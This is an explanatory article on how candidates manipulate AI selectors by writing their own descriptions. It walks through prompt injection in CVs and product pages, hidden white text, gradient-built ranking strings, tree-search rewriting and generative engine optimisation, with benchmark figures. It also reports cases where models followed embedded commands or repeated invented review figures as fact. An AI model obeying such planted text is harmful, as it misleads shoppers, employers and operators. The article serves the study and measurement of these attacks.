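# How candidates can steer an AI system's choice by writing their own descriptions

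## How does a language model choose among candidates that describe themselves?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies also use them to choose which applicants a recruiter sees first, which product a shopper hears about, which web pages are used to answer a question, and which software tool handles a job. A selector is a model, or a system built on one, that makes such a choice, and the applicants, products, pages and tools are its candidates. In most of these settings, the selector reads a self-description, which is text that the candidate or its owner wrote, such as a CV, a product page or a tool description.

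Anyone who writes a self-description has a reason to tailor it to the selector, and much of this tailoring is harmless. For example, a seller who adds a blender's missing wattage also helps the shopper. An edit is manipulative when it raises a candidate's rank through something other than true and relevant information about the candidate. Editing web pages and listings so that AI search and recommendation systems show or cite them more is called generative engine optimization (GEO), which includes both honest and dishonest edits.

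Suppose ten companies sell blenders of about the same price and quality on one shopping site, and a shopper asks the site's AI assistant for a good blender.

### From the request to a ranking

The site may carry far more products than a model can read at once, so a search program that needs less computation first draws up a shortlist, a step called retrieval. Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, used a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, and passed the top 100 on for ranking. Self-descriptions can matter even at this step, because under a word-matching formula, a listing that never uses the word "blender" may not reach the model.

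Software then assembles the prompt, the whole text the model receives. It contains the task set by the operator (the company that runs the selector), the shopper's request, and the shortlisted candidates with their self-descriptions. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares fifteen ways to edit product text, uses a typical prompt. It contains the model's role as a recommendation assistant, the request, a numbered list of products with names and descriptions, and an instruction to rank them all from best to worst. The model writes a list, which ordinary code converts into what the shopper sees. This last step can also fail. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the code could not find a given product in the output in 3.6% of runs on unedited lists.

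Hiring systems work in much the same way, with job requirements and screening rules in place of the shopper's request.

### One at a time, in pairs, or as a list

The operator can use pointwise scoring, in which the model sees one blender per question and returns a yes or no, a grade, or a score out of 100, and software sorts the results. For the sorting to be reliable, a 72 for one blender has to mean the same as a 72 for the next, which is difficult to ensure. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) notes that sorting separate scores requires them to be calibrated to a common scale, while a ranking needs only relative order.

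Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) show in *Can AI Judge You?* that a model's response to changes in a CV can depend on the form of the question. They removed required qualifications from CVs for fourteen kinds of job, or added desirable ones, and tested four recent open-weight models (models whose makers publish the internal numbers) on the original and edited versions. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three desirable ones were added. When asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the same model always answered yes, whichever version it was given.

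In pairwise comparison, the model sees two candidates at a time and picks the better one, so it doesn't have to score them all on a common scale. Comparing every pair takes 45 questions for ten blenders and 4,950 for a hundred.

Listwise ranking puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks for the whole order, or for the single best. It takes only one question, but it works less well on long lists. Ebrahimi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024, either grade each of 100 passages or choose from all 100 at once. On one standard web-search test, where 1 means a perfect top ten, grading scored 0.748 and the single choice scored 0.518. Word matching alone had scored 0.497. A specialised ranking model that worked through the same passages twenty at a time scored 0.731, so the problem seems to be very long lists more than listwise ranking itself, and a list of ten blenders is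 short enough to avoid it.

The format also affects how a description can manipulate the model's choice. If the model sees one blender per prompt, that blender's description can change only its own score. If all ten blenders share a prompt, a sentence in one description can also affect how the model treats the other nine.

### Instructions and descriptions in one stream

A person handed a job advertisement and a pile of CVs knows which document came from the employer, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can only predict what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers once slipped commands into form fields, but programmers could fix the underlying problem because a database can treat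 a field as pure data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent way to keep data separate from instructions. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to old telephone networks, where control signals and voices shared a line, so the right whistle could operate the switch. AT&T solved that by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Prompt injection is text placed in the material a model reads to make it depart from the task its operator set. It works because the model receives its instructions and that material through the same channel. The writer doesn't need access to the system, as long as the system will read the text. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve the applicant.

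Roy and colleagues treat the problem as one of authority. An applicant may describe a qualification in unusual words, and it is the selector's job to recognise that it meets a requirement. But an applicant who writes that the requirement does not apply is trying to change the rule, which applicants have no right to do. The model receives both kinds of statement in plain English, in the same prompt. Three of the four models they tested frequently followed instructions embedded in CVs when the system had no protection. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness, because the known defences try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one.

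*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates instruction injection from data injection. Instruction injection tells the selector what to do, while data injection adds material, such as lists of skills or invented experience, without giving an order. A blender's listing could include a command to rank it first, or a concealed list of features that the blender lacks. Promotional rewriting is fluent, visible rewording meant to make the selector favor the candidate. It contains no command and would look like ordinary advertising to a shopper.

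Either kind of injection can be written as hidden text, which software extracts from a document but a human reader does not see. A PDF or web page can store characters that are not visible when the page is displayed, such as white letters on a white background, letters one point high, or letters beyond the edge of the page. The selector usually receives the stored characters rather than the displayed page.

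Website owners were using these tricks long before language models. Early search engines ranked pages partly by the words on them, so owners repeated popular search terms far more often than readers would want. Search Engine Land's *Toxins & search engine spam penalties* lists this keyword stuffing among the oldest spam tactics. Owners who did not want to spoil the page for visitors hid the words, and Google's spam policies still list white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen and text with a font size of zero. Google has since said that hidden text does not help a page rank higher, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page*. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because early search engines could count hidden words but could not follow hidden instructions, as a language model may.

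### The candidate's own word

Even if an engineer could separate instructions from data perfectly, the model would still often have no information about a candidate beyond the candidate's own description. If a blender's description includes the claim that it is the quietest on the market, the model can't run the blender to check. In the experiments of Nimase and colleagues, the model has only the name and the description.

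Real shops often provide more than product descriptions. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store where shopping models also saw prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews, and the models used them. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an extra 0.1 of a star raised that chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. A selector can therefore use outside evidence when it has some, but a CV or a new software tool rarely comes with a star rating.

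Wording has more influence when candidates are closely matched. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models could not consistently pick the CV of the better-qualified applicant and did not reliably abstain when two applicants were equally qualified. A model asked to rank ten near-identical blenders will still produce a ranking, and the wording of their descriptions is one of the few differences it can use to break ties.

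### What the writer can see of the selector

How effectively an attacker can tailor a description to the selector depends on their access to it. White-box access means having the selector's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. An attacker can use them to calculate which wording changes raise a product's ranking, but only if the model's maker has published the weights or someone has leaked them. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. A blender company with this access to the shopping assistant can test different descriptions and keep the one that ranks best.

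Many candidates can neither inspect the system nor test it. Zhang and colleagues assume that a job applicant knows employers use automated screening but cannot see the system's prompt or send it test CVs. A candidate who has the model's weights may still not know its prompt. Nimase and colleagues gave the white-box attackers in their main experiments the model but not the ranking prompt, reasoning that a shop's instructions stay private even when its model is public.

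### Position bias, and how to measure an edit fairly

A model may rank the same ten blenders differently if they appear in a different order in the prompt. This is position bias, a model's tendency to favour some places in the list. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports tests in which models chose the better of two summaries. Swapping their order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

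Which position a model favours depends on the model and the task. All four models in the CV study by Roy and colleagues favoured the CV they saw second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first, and 58% more often when it came second. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, also found that a small Llama model favoured later positions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), by contrast, models favoured earlier positions, and more strongly as the lists grew. The shopping models tested by Allouah and colleagues all favoured the top row of the page but differed in which columns they favoured. Claude Sonnet 4 selected a product five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position helped little.

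People favour early positions at least as much as language models do, and perhaps more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which human participants favoured early positions far more than most of the models did.

There is evidence that position bias is smaller in stronger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of English exam questions from option A through to D. Accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by an average of 20.7 percentage points for a very small model, and by four to five points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no effect. However, exam questions have a right answer, which limits the influence of position. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was little affected by position on exams, but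 when Roy and colleagues tested it on pairs of CVs, it chose the stronger CV 45% more often when that CV came second. A model choosing among ten similar blenders has even less basis for preferring one over another.

For anyone testing manipulation, position bias is a trap. Say that one company rewrites its description and its blender climbs from eighth place to third. If the list also came in a different order the second time, the new wording may have done nothing. Nimase and colleagues therefore put each list into ten random orders, take the blender's median rank, and run the unedited and the edited description through the same ten orders. Rank gain is then the number of places won. Divided by the largest possible climb, so that lists of different lengths compare, it is

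(rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1),

which for a move from eighth to third among ten gives 5/9, or about 0.56. The unedited baseline matters for another reason: 9% of the products in their tests ranked first before anyone had touched them, and a careless count would credit those to the attack.

The choice of test can affect the measured gain more than the manipulation being studied. A set of manipulated descriptions had an average gain of 0.25 under the attack's own published test script, but only 0.05 when Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts under their shared procedure. That procedure changed the prompt's wording and format as well as the handling of list order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from shuffling the list.

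## Which kinds of text move the choice, and by how much?

A company whose blender ranks eighth can try to change that in four ways. It can write a command to the selector, make bolder claims about the blender, have a program build a string of tokens from the model's weights, or keep editing and testing until the blender moves up. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, wrote the attacker's goal as a formula, which in simplified form is

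maximise E[ S(a + d) ] over every permitted text a.

Here d is the existing description and a is the text the company adds to it. S is the blender's score, based on its position in the model's answer. With ten products, the first one listed scores 10, the next 9, and so on, and a missing product scores 0. E is the average over many runs, because the order of the products in the prompt and the randomness in the model's output both affect the result. If the company doesn't want a shopper or the site to notice the addition, it can limit a to short, fluent text.

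### Commands and claims

Writing a command requires no access to the system and very little skill, but anyone who reads the raw text can see what the command is for.

A claim gives the model more reasons to choose the product without changing the model's task. In the simplest version, the seller asks a chatbot for one persuasive sentence and adds it to the end of the listing. Researchers have more often tested rewriting the whole description in a set style. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), who introduced generative engine optimization, supplied eight styles: adding statistics, quotations or references, adopting an authoritative tone, using technical terms or unusual words, and making the prose smoother or simpler. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) added one that combines the others and one that puts a short summary, written for language models, above the original text.

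Puerto and colleagues class all of these as legitimate improvements. That seems generous for some of them, because a model rewriting only from a product description has no source for a new statistic or quotation and may well invent one.

Persuasive wording can raise a score even where there is a right answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), language models marked solutions to maths problems, and persuasive language raised the marks of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average. The effect was not much smaller in larger models.

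*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) trained a model to rewrite descriptions to raise a product's ranking. The model was first trained on ordinary product descriptions so that its output would sound like one, then penalised whenever the promoted product scored below a shopper's top item. The systems under attack were recommenders that convert descriptions into numbers, rather than chatbots reading a list. The paper also tried giving a large model a few successful examples to imitate, which produced more fluent descriptions but slightly smaller gains.

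### Strings built from the weights

With white-box access, the added text doesn't have to mean anything. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, invented a catalogue of ten coffee machines and gave it to Llama-2, an open-weight model from 2023, with a request for an affordable one. They wanted the reply to open with the number 1 and the name of their target machine. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with the weights can compute how likely that opening is. The attack tries to minimise

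L(a) = −log P("1. [target's name]" | prompt containing a),

which gets smaller as the opening becomes more likely. A program starts from a row of placeholder tokens. In each round it uses the gradient, an estimate of how L would change if one token replaced another, to shortlist replacements, and then swaps one in. Kumar and Lakkaraju call the result a strategic text sequence. It looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

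Even in the first demonstration, the string worked best under the conditions in which the program had built it. The model almost never recommended one target, a $199 machine, to someone who wanted an affordable one. Within 100 rounds of building the string, the machine was the top recommendation, but the ten machines had always been listed in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the catalogue, the string raised the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. For a second target, an $89 machine that usually came second, the string hurt about as often as it helped when the catalogue was shuffled. Shuffling the catalogue while the program was building the string made the result much more reliable.

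The same idea works against a model that judges rival answers to a question. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi and colleagues (2024) present JudgeDeceiver, an attack that adds a string to one answer so that the judge picks it. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of such attacks, the string is jointly optimised to push the judge towards the attacker's preferred verdict, work wherever the answer appears in the list, and read naturally enough to pass a filter. Shi and colleagues also report success against AI-powered search and models that select software tools.

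Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that could make a judge give its maximum score to any text they were added to. Judges that scored each text separately were much more vulnerable to these phrases than judges that compared two texts.

A jumble of fragments is easy to spot, so later methods also optimise for fluency. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds two penalties to the ranking goal, one for improbable wording and one for giveaway words such as "recommend". It works on a grid of numbers that stands for the text instead of swapping tokens. It adjusts the numbers, with some random noise, and converts them into words at the end. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) think this conversion weakens the method, because the words only approximate the optimised numbers. In one of their runs, a StealthRank text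 for a book put it first after 299 rounds and ninth after 999.

Rank Anything First (RAF) writes real tokens from left to right. It gives more weight to fluency when the context leaves little choice about the next word, and more weight to raising the product's rank when many words would fit. Sometimes the resulting text reads well but doesn't change the rank, and sometimes different products end up with the same stock phrases about stainless steel bodies.

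### Search guided by the ranks that come back

An attacker without the model's weights can still learn from the selector's answers. Pfrommer and colleagues adapted a tree search that others had developed to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. One language model writes several candidate texts. The selector ranks the products with each text in place, and the program keeps the texts with the best average score. The writing model then receives their scores and writes variations on them. These steps repeat until the promoted product ranks near the top or the search reaches its limit.

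The test used 50 categories of real products, with eight products in each, and the promoted product was always the one the model had ranked lowest. That product rose an average of 3.4 places with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. More capable models were not more resistant, at least among these models from 2023 and 2024.

An attacker's search may find a text that is a command, a claim or a mixture of the two. When Tang and colleagues ran the tree search for comparison, between 50% and 76% of its texts contained forceful promotional phrases from their list of banned wording. *Turning Bias into Bugs* uses a narrower search, in which the program chooses only among style changes that preserve the meaning and learns from a judge's scores which changes raise the score.

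### Fifteen methods under one prompt

These results are hard to compare because each team chose its own products, prompt, model and targets. Nimase and colleagues built GEO-BENCH, published in May 2026, to test the methods under the same conditions. They ran the three gradient methods, the tree search, the single persuasive sentence and the ten rewriting styles. They targeted every product in 83 short lists in turn, which gave 729 targets. The main selector was Llama-3.1-8B, and the team then gave the same edited texts to Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, all models from 2024. Every selector received the same prompt, with the lists in the same ten random orders.

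They report normalized rank gain, the share of the longest possible climb that an edit achieves. Suppose that a blender's median place over the ten orders is 7 before an edit and 5.5 after it. (A median of ten whole numbers can fall halfway between two of them.) In a list of ten, the gain is

(7 − 5.5) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.17.

A product missing from the model's output counts as one place below last. The best method in the benchmark had an average gain close to the one in this example.

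| Method | What the attacker uses | Average gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Targets moved to first place | Average gain, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic text sequence (30 targets only) | weights | 0.013 | 0% | −0.002 |
| RAF | weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 |
| StealthRank | weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
| One persuasive sentence | nothing | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| Summary for language models | nothing | 0.079 | 15% | 0.079 |
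| Authoritative tone | nothing | 0.083 | 9% | 0.048 |
| Added statistics | nothing | 0.090 | 10% | 0.048 |
| Added references | nothing | 0.098 | 12% | 0.070 |
| Added quotations | nothing | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 |
| All styles combined | nothing | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |
| Tree search | ranks returned by the selector | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |

In a list of ten, 0.031 is about a quarter of a place and 0.179 is about 1.6 places. These averages are modest, but they combine many products that hardly moved with some that moved a long way. Tree search moved nearly one in four target products to first place, the position a seller cares about most.

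The four styles missing from the table are smoother prose, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words. None gained more than 0.02 on Llama. They mostly change a description's wording, while the styles that worked tend to add content, such as a figure, a quotation or a superlative. So the selectors seem to respond more to extra claims than to better writing.

Feedback also helped a lot. The same small model wrote both the single sentences and the tree-search texts, and testing its attempts raised the gain from 0.053 to 0.179. Single sentences from a better writer, GPT-4o-mini, gained only 0.042. But tree search did not clearly beat the combined rewrite, which is written without querying the selector. The difference on Llama was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the two were practically tied on GPT-4o-mini.

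The methods ranked similarly on all four language models, but the size of the gains varied. The combined rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B, more than three times its gain on GPT-4o-mini. Nimase and colleagues also tested a cross-encoder, an older kind of ranking model that scores how well each product matches the request independently of the other products. On that model, adding quotations lowered the product's rank (a gain of −0.103), while the summary produced the largest gain, 0.288. Quotations may therefore make a language model rank a product higher without making the product a better match for the request, although the study did not ask human shoppers for their views.

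### Why the weights did not help

The attackers with the most access did worst, probably because they had the model's weights but not the prompt. Each gradient method built its strings around its own prompt. RAF, for example, optimised for a reply that opens a list in JSON, a format for structured data, while the benchmark's prompt asked for a plain numbered list. A string built this way makes a particular opening more likely after a particular prompt, but nothing in the procedure makes it work after other prompts. A claim such as "this blender outperforms its rivals" carries over more easily because its meaning doesn't depend on the prompt.

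Tree search had no access to the model's weights, but it ran every candidate text through the real system, including the deployed prompt. It was the only method that could develop its text under the conditions of the final test. Nimase and colleagues could rule out some other explanations. All three gradient methods shuffled the products while building their strings, so a fixed product order was not the problem. Computing power was not the problem either, since tree search used about 300 hours on GPUs, the chips that run these models, compared with about 400 for RAF and 430 for StealthRank.

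Gradients may still be useful, because the benchmark did not include the direct test, which would be to build strings on the deployed prompt itself. Weighting every dataset equally also lowers RAF's average, since RAF gained 0.18 on the largest of the five datasets and lowered the target's rank on two others. Weighting every product equally raises the average from 0.026 to 0.097. RAF then beats the single sentence but still trails tree search and five of the six best rewrites.

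The drop from 0.25 to 0.05 for StealthRank's texts under a different test script fits the same explanation. On the catalogues that Kumar and Lakkaraju released, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. StealthRank's released code wraps the conversation in markers designed for Llama-2, although the model is Llama-3.1, both when it builds the texts and when it scores them. It therefore scored the texts in surroundings much like those in which it had built them. The shared test used the correct markers, but its other changes to the prompt and the list order may also account for part of the drop.

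There were earlier signs of this fragility. Tang and colleagues reported that StealthRank, run on Llama-3.1-8B, moved products to an average place of 1.46 in lists of ten from these catalogues. Xing and colleagues ran it on the same model and catalogues and got averages between 5.2 and 7.3, depending on the product type. With no edits, the average place in a list of ten is 5.5.

RAF's gain also shrank in a later test. Its reported average place of 3.69 on those catalogues corresponds to a gain of about 0.20, but GEO-BENCH reports a gain of only 0.02 on the same data. The three papers share an author, Xiyang Hu, so these are largely corrections from within one research group, which makes them more convincing than a rival's failure to reproduce a result.

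Text optimised on a small open model also works poorly on a large closed one. Xing and colleagues optimised texts on Llama-3.1-8B with two methods, RAF and StealthRank, then gave them to GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. The products' average rank was 5.76 with RAF and 5.95 with StealthRank, so neither method had any visible benefit.

### Smaller effects, and less for everyone

In 2025, Puerto and colleagues had already cast doubt on rewriting. Their benchmark contains more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. In the shopping tests, the model receives about ten products and recommends the best five, citing each one. The researchers measure how much earlier the answer cites a product after its description changes.

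With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement. The summary for language models raised the average position by 0.36 of a place in retail and 0.24 in video games, and the combined rewrite raised it by 0.18 in retail. Even in the best of these cases, 61% of products stayed where they were, 26% rose and 13% fell. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, also from 2024, no method gave a significant gain, and in retail all ten methods lowered the average position.

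Moving a product to the top of the list in the prompt had a much larger effect than rewriting its description. In retail, the product gained 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini, nearly eight times as much as with the best rewrite. A seller who can influence the order in which the search program passes products to the model may therefore do better than one who rewrites the description.

Puerto and colleagues also let several sellers rewrite at once, from one product in ten up to all ten. The average gain per seller fell steadily as more took part and ended near zero. It has to end there in a fixed ranking, because one product can move up only if another moves down.

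GEO-BENCH found larger effects for the same styles, even on the same model. On GPT-4o-mini, the combined rewrite and the summary gained the equivalent of about 0.7 of a place in a list of ten. The difference in requests is a likelier reason than the choice of texts. C-SEO Bench uses specific queries, while GEO-BENCH replaces them with a template that names only a type of item, such as a book or a web page. Fewer candidates are clearly wrong for such a vague request, so wording can affect the choice more. Neither team tested this explanation directly. The choice of texts is probably not the main reason, because the combined rewrite gained 0.18 on documents that Nimase and colleagues took from C-SEO Bench, although that test used Llama, whose choices are easier to change.

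The earlier studies claimed larger effects because of what they chose to measure and what they chose to promote. Aggarwal and colleagues mainly measured how much of an answer's text was about a given source. Puerto and colleagues object that a source can get more words without the model citing it earlier, and note that Aggarwal's own results look weaker after accounting for position. Kumar and Lakkaraju promoted two invented coffee machines in one invented catalogue.

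Pfrommer and colleagues had much more data, but they always promoted the lowest-ranked product, which has the most room to climb. They also allowed their search to write commands. Nimase and colleagues promoted every product, including those already near the top, and told the writing model not to address the selector. On shortened descriptions of largely the same products, their tree search gained 0.32, or a little over two places in a list of eight, with Llama-3.1-8B. Both figures can be right because they describe different attacks on different models.

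### Commands and claims on newer models

GEO-BENCH leaves out much that matters in practice. Its lists have at most ten items, its selectors are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of its fifteen methods is a plain command. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, a July 2026 test by Caville, Kayser and colleagues, fills some of these gaps. It used two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and full web pages about restaurants, hotels and tours. The researchers saved the pages that a live search returned, edited one offline and gave the whole set back to the model in the same order. A second copy of Sonnet 5 wrote the edits, saw how the business ranked and tried again, up to 20 times.

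Some of the 23 techniques compared differed only in whether the text made a claim or gave a command. In the page's visible text, claims gained 0.958 on average and commands 0.208. The difference was widest with Sonnet 5, where claims gained 0.917 and commands 0.042. Sonnet sometimes identified the commands as embedded instructions and named the page they came from, but it did not consistently flag the claims.

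These gains can't be compared with those in GEO-BENCH, because Caville and colleagues counted the best rank in up to 20 attempts and nearly always promoted a business that the original answer had left out. The averages also come from only twelve trials for claims and twelve for commands, with six of each on Sonnet 5. The difference between claims and commands is still large, and it doesn't depend on the scale. But it may not hold for every model, since most of the models Roy and colleagues tested on CVs frequently followed embedded instructions.

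In one run, Sonnet 5 initially left a wildlife tour operator out of its top three. After the attacking model added general praise to the operator's page, Sonnet 5 gave it an honourable mention. The answer cited review counts and ratings from a well-known platform for the leading operators, so the attacker invented similar figures for this one. The operator rose to second place, but the answer still attributed the figures to the company's marketing. When the attacker repeated the figures throughout the page, the operator dropped out of the ranking again. With fewer repetitions, it reached first place, and the answer presented the invented figures as fact.

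Much of the success came from repeated attempts. With the full set of techniques, none of the 46 trials against Sonnet 5 succeeded on the first attempt, but 26% had succeeded by the twentieth. For Haiku 4.5, the success rate rose from 13% to 61%. The promoted businesses never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages, so luck does not explain the results. When Caville and colleagues retested the successful texts in fresh sessions, the promoted business came first in 94% of runs with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

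Texts developed against Sonnet, the stronger model, also worked on Haiku, the weaker one. For one of the restaurant queries, texts that had succeeded against Sonnet put the business first in every run with Haiku, while texts developed on Haiku put it first in only 17.5% of runs with Sonnet.

The study covers four queries and one company's models, and its attackers were free to lie. In six of the eight combinations of query and model, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, so the experiment only partly tests what a business can do with its own description. Caville and colleagues also did not test whether an edited page would still reach the model through a live search.

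## Can sellers and websites steer real shopping assistants and AI search?

Most of the experiments so far gave the edited text directly to the model. On the open web, a search program first has to pick a blender company's page from a great many others. According to *SAGEO Arena* (2026), GEO research has mostly skipped this step and assumed that the search program would still pick the page after the edit.

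Tests on working products get closer to the real situation. In some, researchers changed a text and the recommendation changed with it. In others, researchers found that sellers had planted text and assistants cited it, but these tests don't show what the assistants would have recommended without it.

### Planted pages on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) ran an early test of the first kind at the beginning of 2024. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, they set up 50 web pages advertising invented cameras, books and news sites, then asked two AI search products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations. They coined the term "preference manipulation attack" for text on a web page or in a tool's description that makes a model favour the owner's product over competing products. Most of their attacks on search were instruction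 injections, which they could write as hidden text.

In one test, Bing had to choose among invented cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented cameras in 34.0% of cases without an injection. When their pages included one, in text hidden from visitors, the rate rose to 59.4%, about the same as the 57.9% for the real cameras. The rates don't have to add up to 100% because Bing could recommend several cameras in one answer.

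Another test used only two invented cameras. Bing always recommended both until one camera's page contained an injection. It then recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending that camera every time, so the whole effect came from recommending the other less often.

The injection could also sit on a page unrelated to the product. Nestaas and colleagues placed an injection on a separate site that told Bing to promote an invented newspaper and leave out the other news sources. This worked in at most 25% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% for injections on a product's own page. It worked best when the page with the injection came last in the search results, whereas website owners normally want to rank near the top. In 80% of the successful runs, Bing never mentioned that page, so a user would have had no way of knowing where the recommendation came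 from.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers had to name their own domain in the query, because their pages ranked far too low for an ordinary request to find them. One small test avoided this problem by using the laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which already ranked near the top of searches for the laboratory's name. The researchers added a footnote claiming that this page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing Copilot and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main website, which was the highest-ranked result. The footnote changed the answer to an ordinary question, but pages probably face far less competition in a search for one laboratory's name than in a search for a good blender.

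Pfrommer and colleagues also tried their injections outside the laboratory. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that injected prompts that reorder a model's sources can also work on deployed systems.

The products tested have changed since these studies. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after Nestaas and colleagues reported it in March 2024 and began adding more protection to its system. Companies have also replaced the models several times since then.

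### Old spam and new edits in AI search

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, followed web spam through every stage of AI search. They entered 11,800 search terms into Google and looked for spam among the top 50 results for each. From what they found, they chose 1,000 pages, 200 for each of five old tricks:

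- keyword stuffing
- link farms, which are networks of poor-quality sites that link to one another
- redirecting visitors from a trusted site to the promoted one
- cloaking, which means showing one page to search engines and another to visitors
- mixing illicit promotions into copied, legitimate text

They then gave the same queries to nine AI search products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, three times each. They used early versions, such as GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5.

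Hardly any of the spam reached the final list of sources. In 15.7% of cases the product never searched the web at all. Where it did search, retrieval left out 98.2% of the spam pages, and the model writing the answer left out 85.2% of those that remained. The share that got through was therefore

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022,

or about one page in 450. Chen and colleagues report this as a blocking rate of 99.78%.

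That number probably overstates how well AI search recognises spam. ChatGPT didn't search at all for 75.8% of the queries, usually because it mistook the query for a statement. Many products also reword a query before searching, so a page built around one exact phrase is unlikely to come up. When the researchers entered the reworded queries into Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam page, even though Google's spam detection hadn't improved.

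The choice of sample also matters, because every page was included for having ranked well on Google for one particular query. Such a page would be expected to do worse with different wording or on a different search engine, even one with no spam filter. Many of the queries also concerned illegal goods or were popular search terms unrelated to the page. A blender company with a page about blenders is in a much better position than these spammers were.

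The researchers' second experiment is closer to that company's situation. They built 450 small websites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product, and asked the AI search products to recommend some of them. As in the tests of Nestaas and colleagues, the query named the domain. The sites came in nine groups of 50. One group was unedited, one used an old spam trick, and the other seven each had one new kind of edit. The results are each group's share of the test sites that appeared in the answers. If the edits made no difference, each group's share would be about 11%.

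| Product | Unedited | Shorter paragraphs | Predicted search queries added | Tighter focus on the query | Question-and-answer layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Komo | 2.4% | 41.5% | 26.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 22.4% | 16.5% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Storm | 14.0% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 51.6% | 0% | 12.9% | 0% |
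| GPT Researcher | 0% | 59.5% | 24.3% | 0% | 5.4% |

Halving the length of the paragraphs helped on five of the six products. Guessing how each product would reword the shopper's question and adding those phrases to the page also helped on five, but on two of those the gain over the unedited sites was only one or two points.

Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that manipulation aimed at the answer-writing model works where old spam fails, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Chen and colleagues designed the shorter paragraphs to help at the retrieval step and the predicted queries to exploit the rewording step. Neither of their two edits for the answer-writing step (the last two columns) ever took more than 15%. The one sign of an effect on the writing model is that the share of sites with short paragraphs grew between retrieval and the final answer for four of the products.

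These are also shares of the successes, so they don't measure how often an edited page gets recommended. Some are based on very few cases. Every figure for Perplexity is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that it may be based on as few as eight appearances. A seventh product, Open WebUI, retrieved some of the test sites but cited none of them in its answers. ChatGPT and Gemini, two of the most popular products in the study, did not open the sites at all, so the experiment has no results for them.

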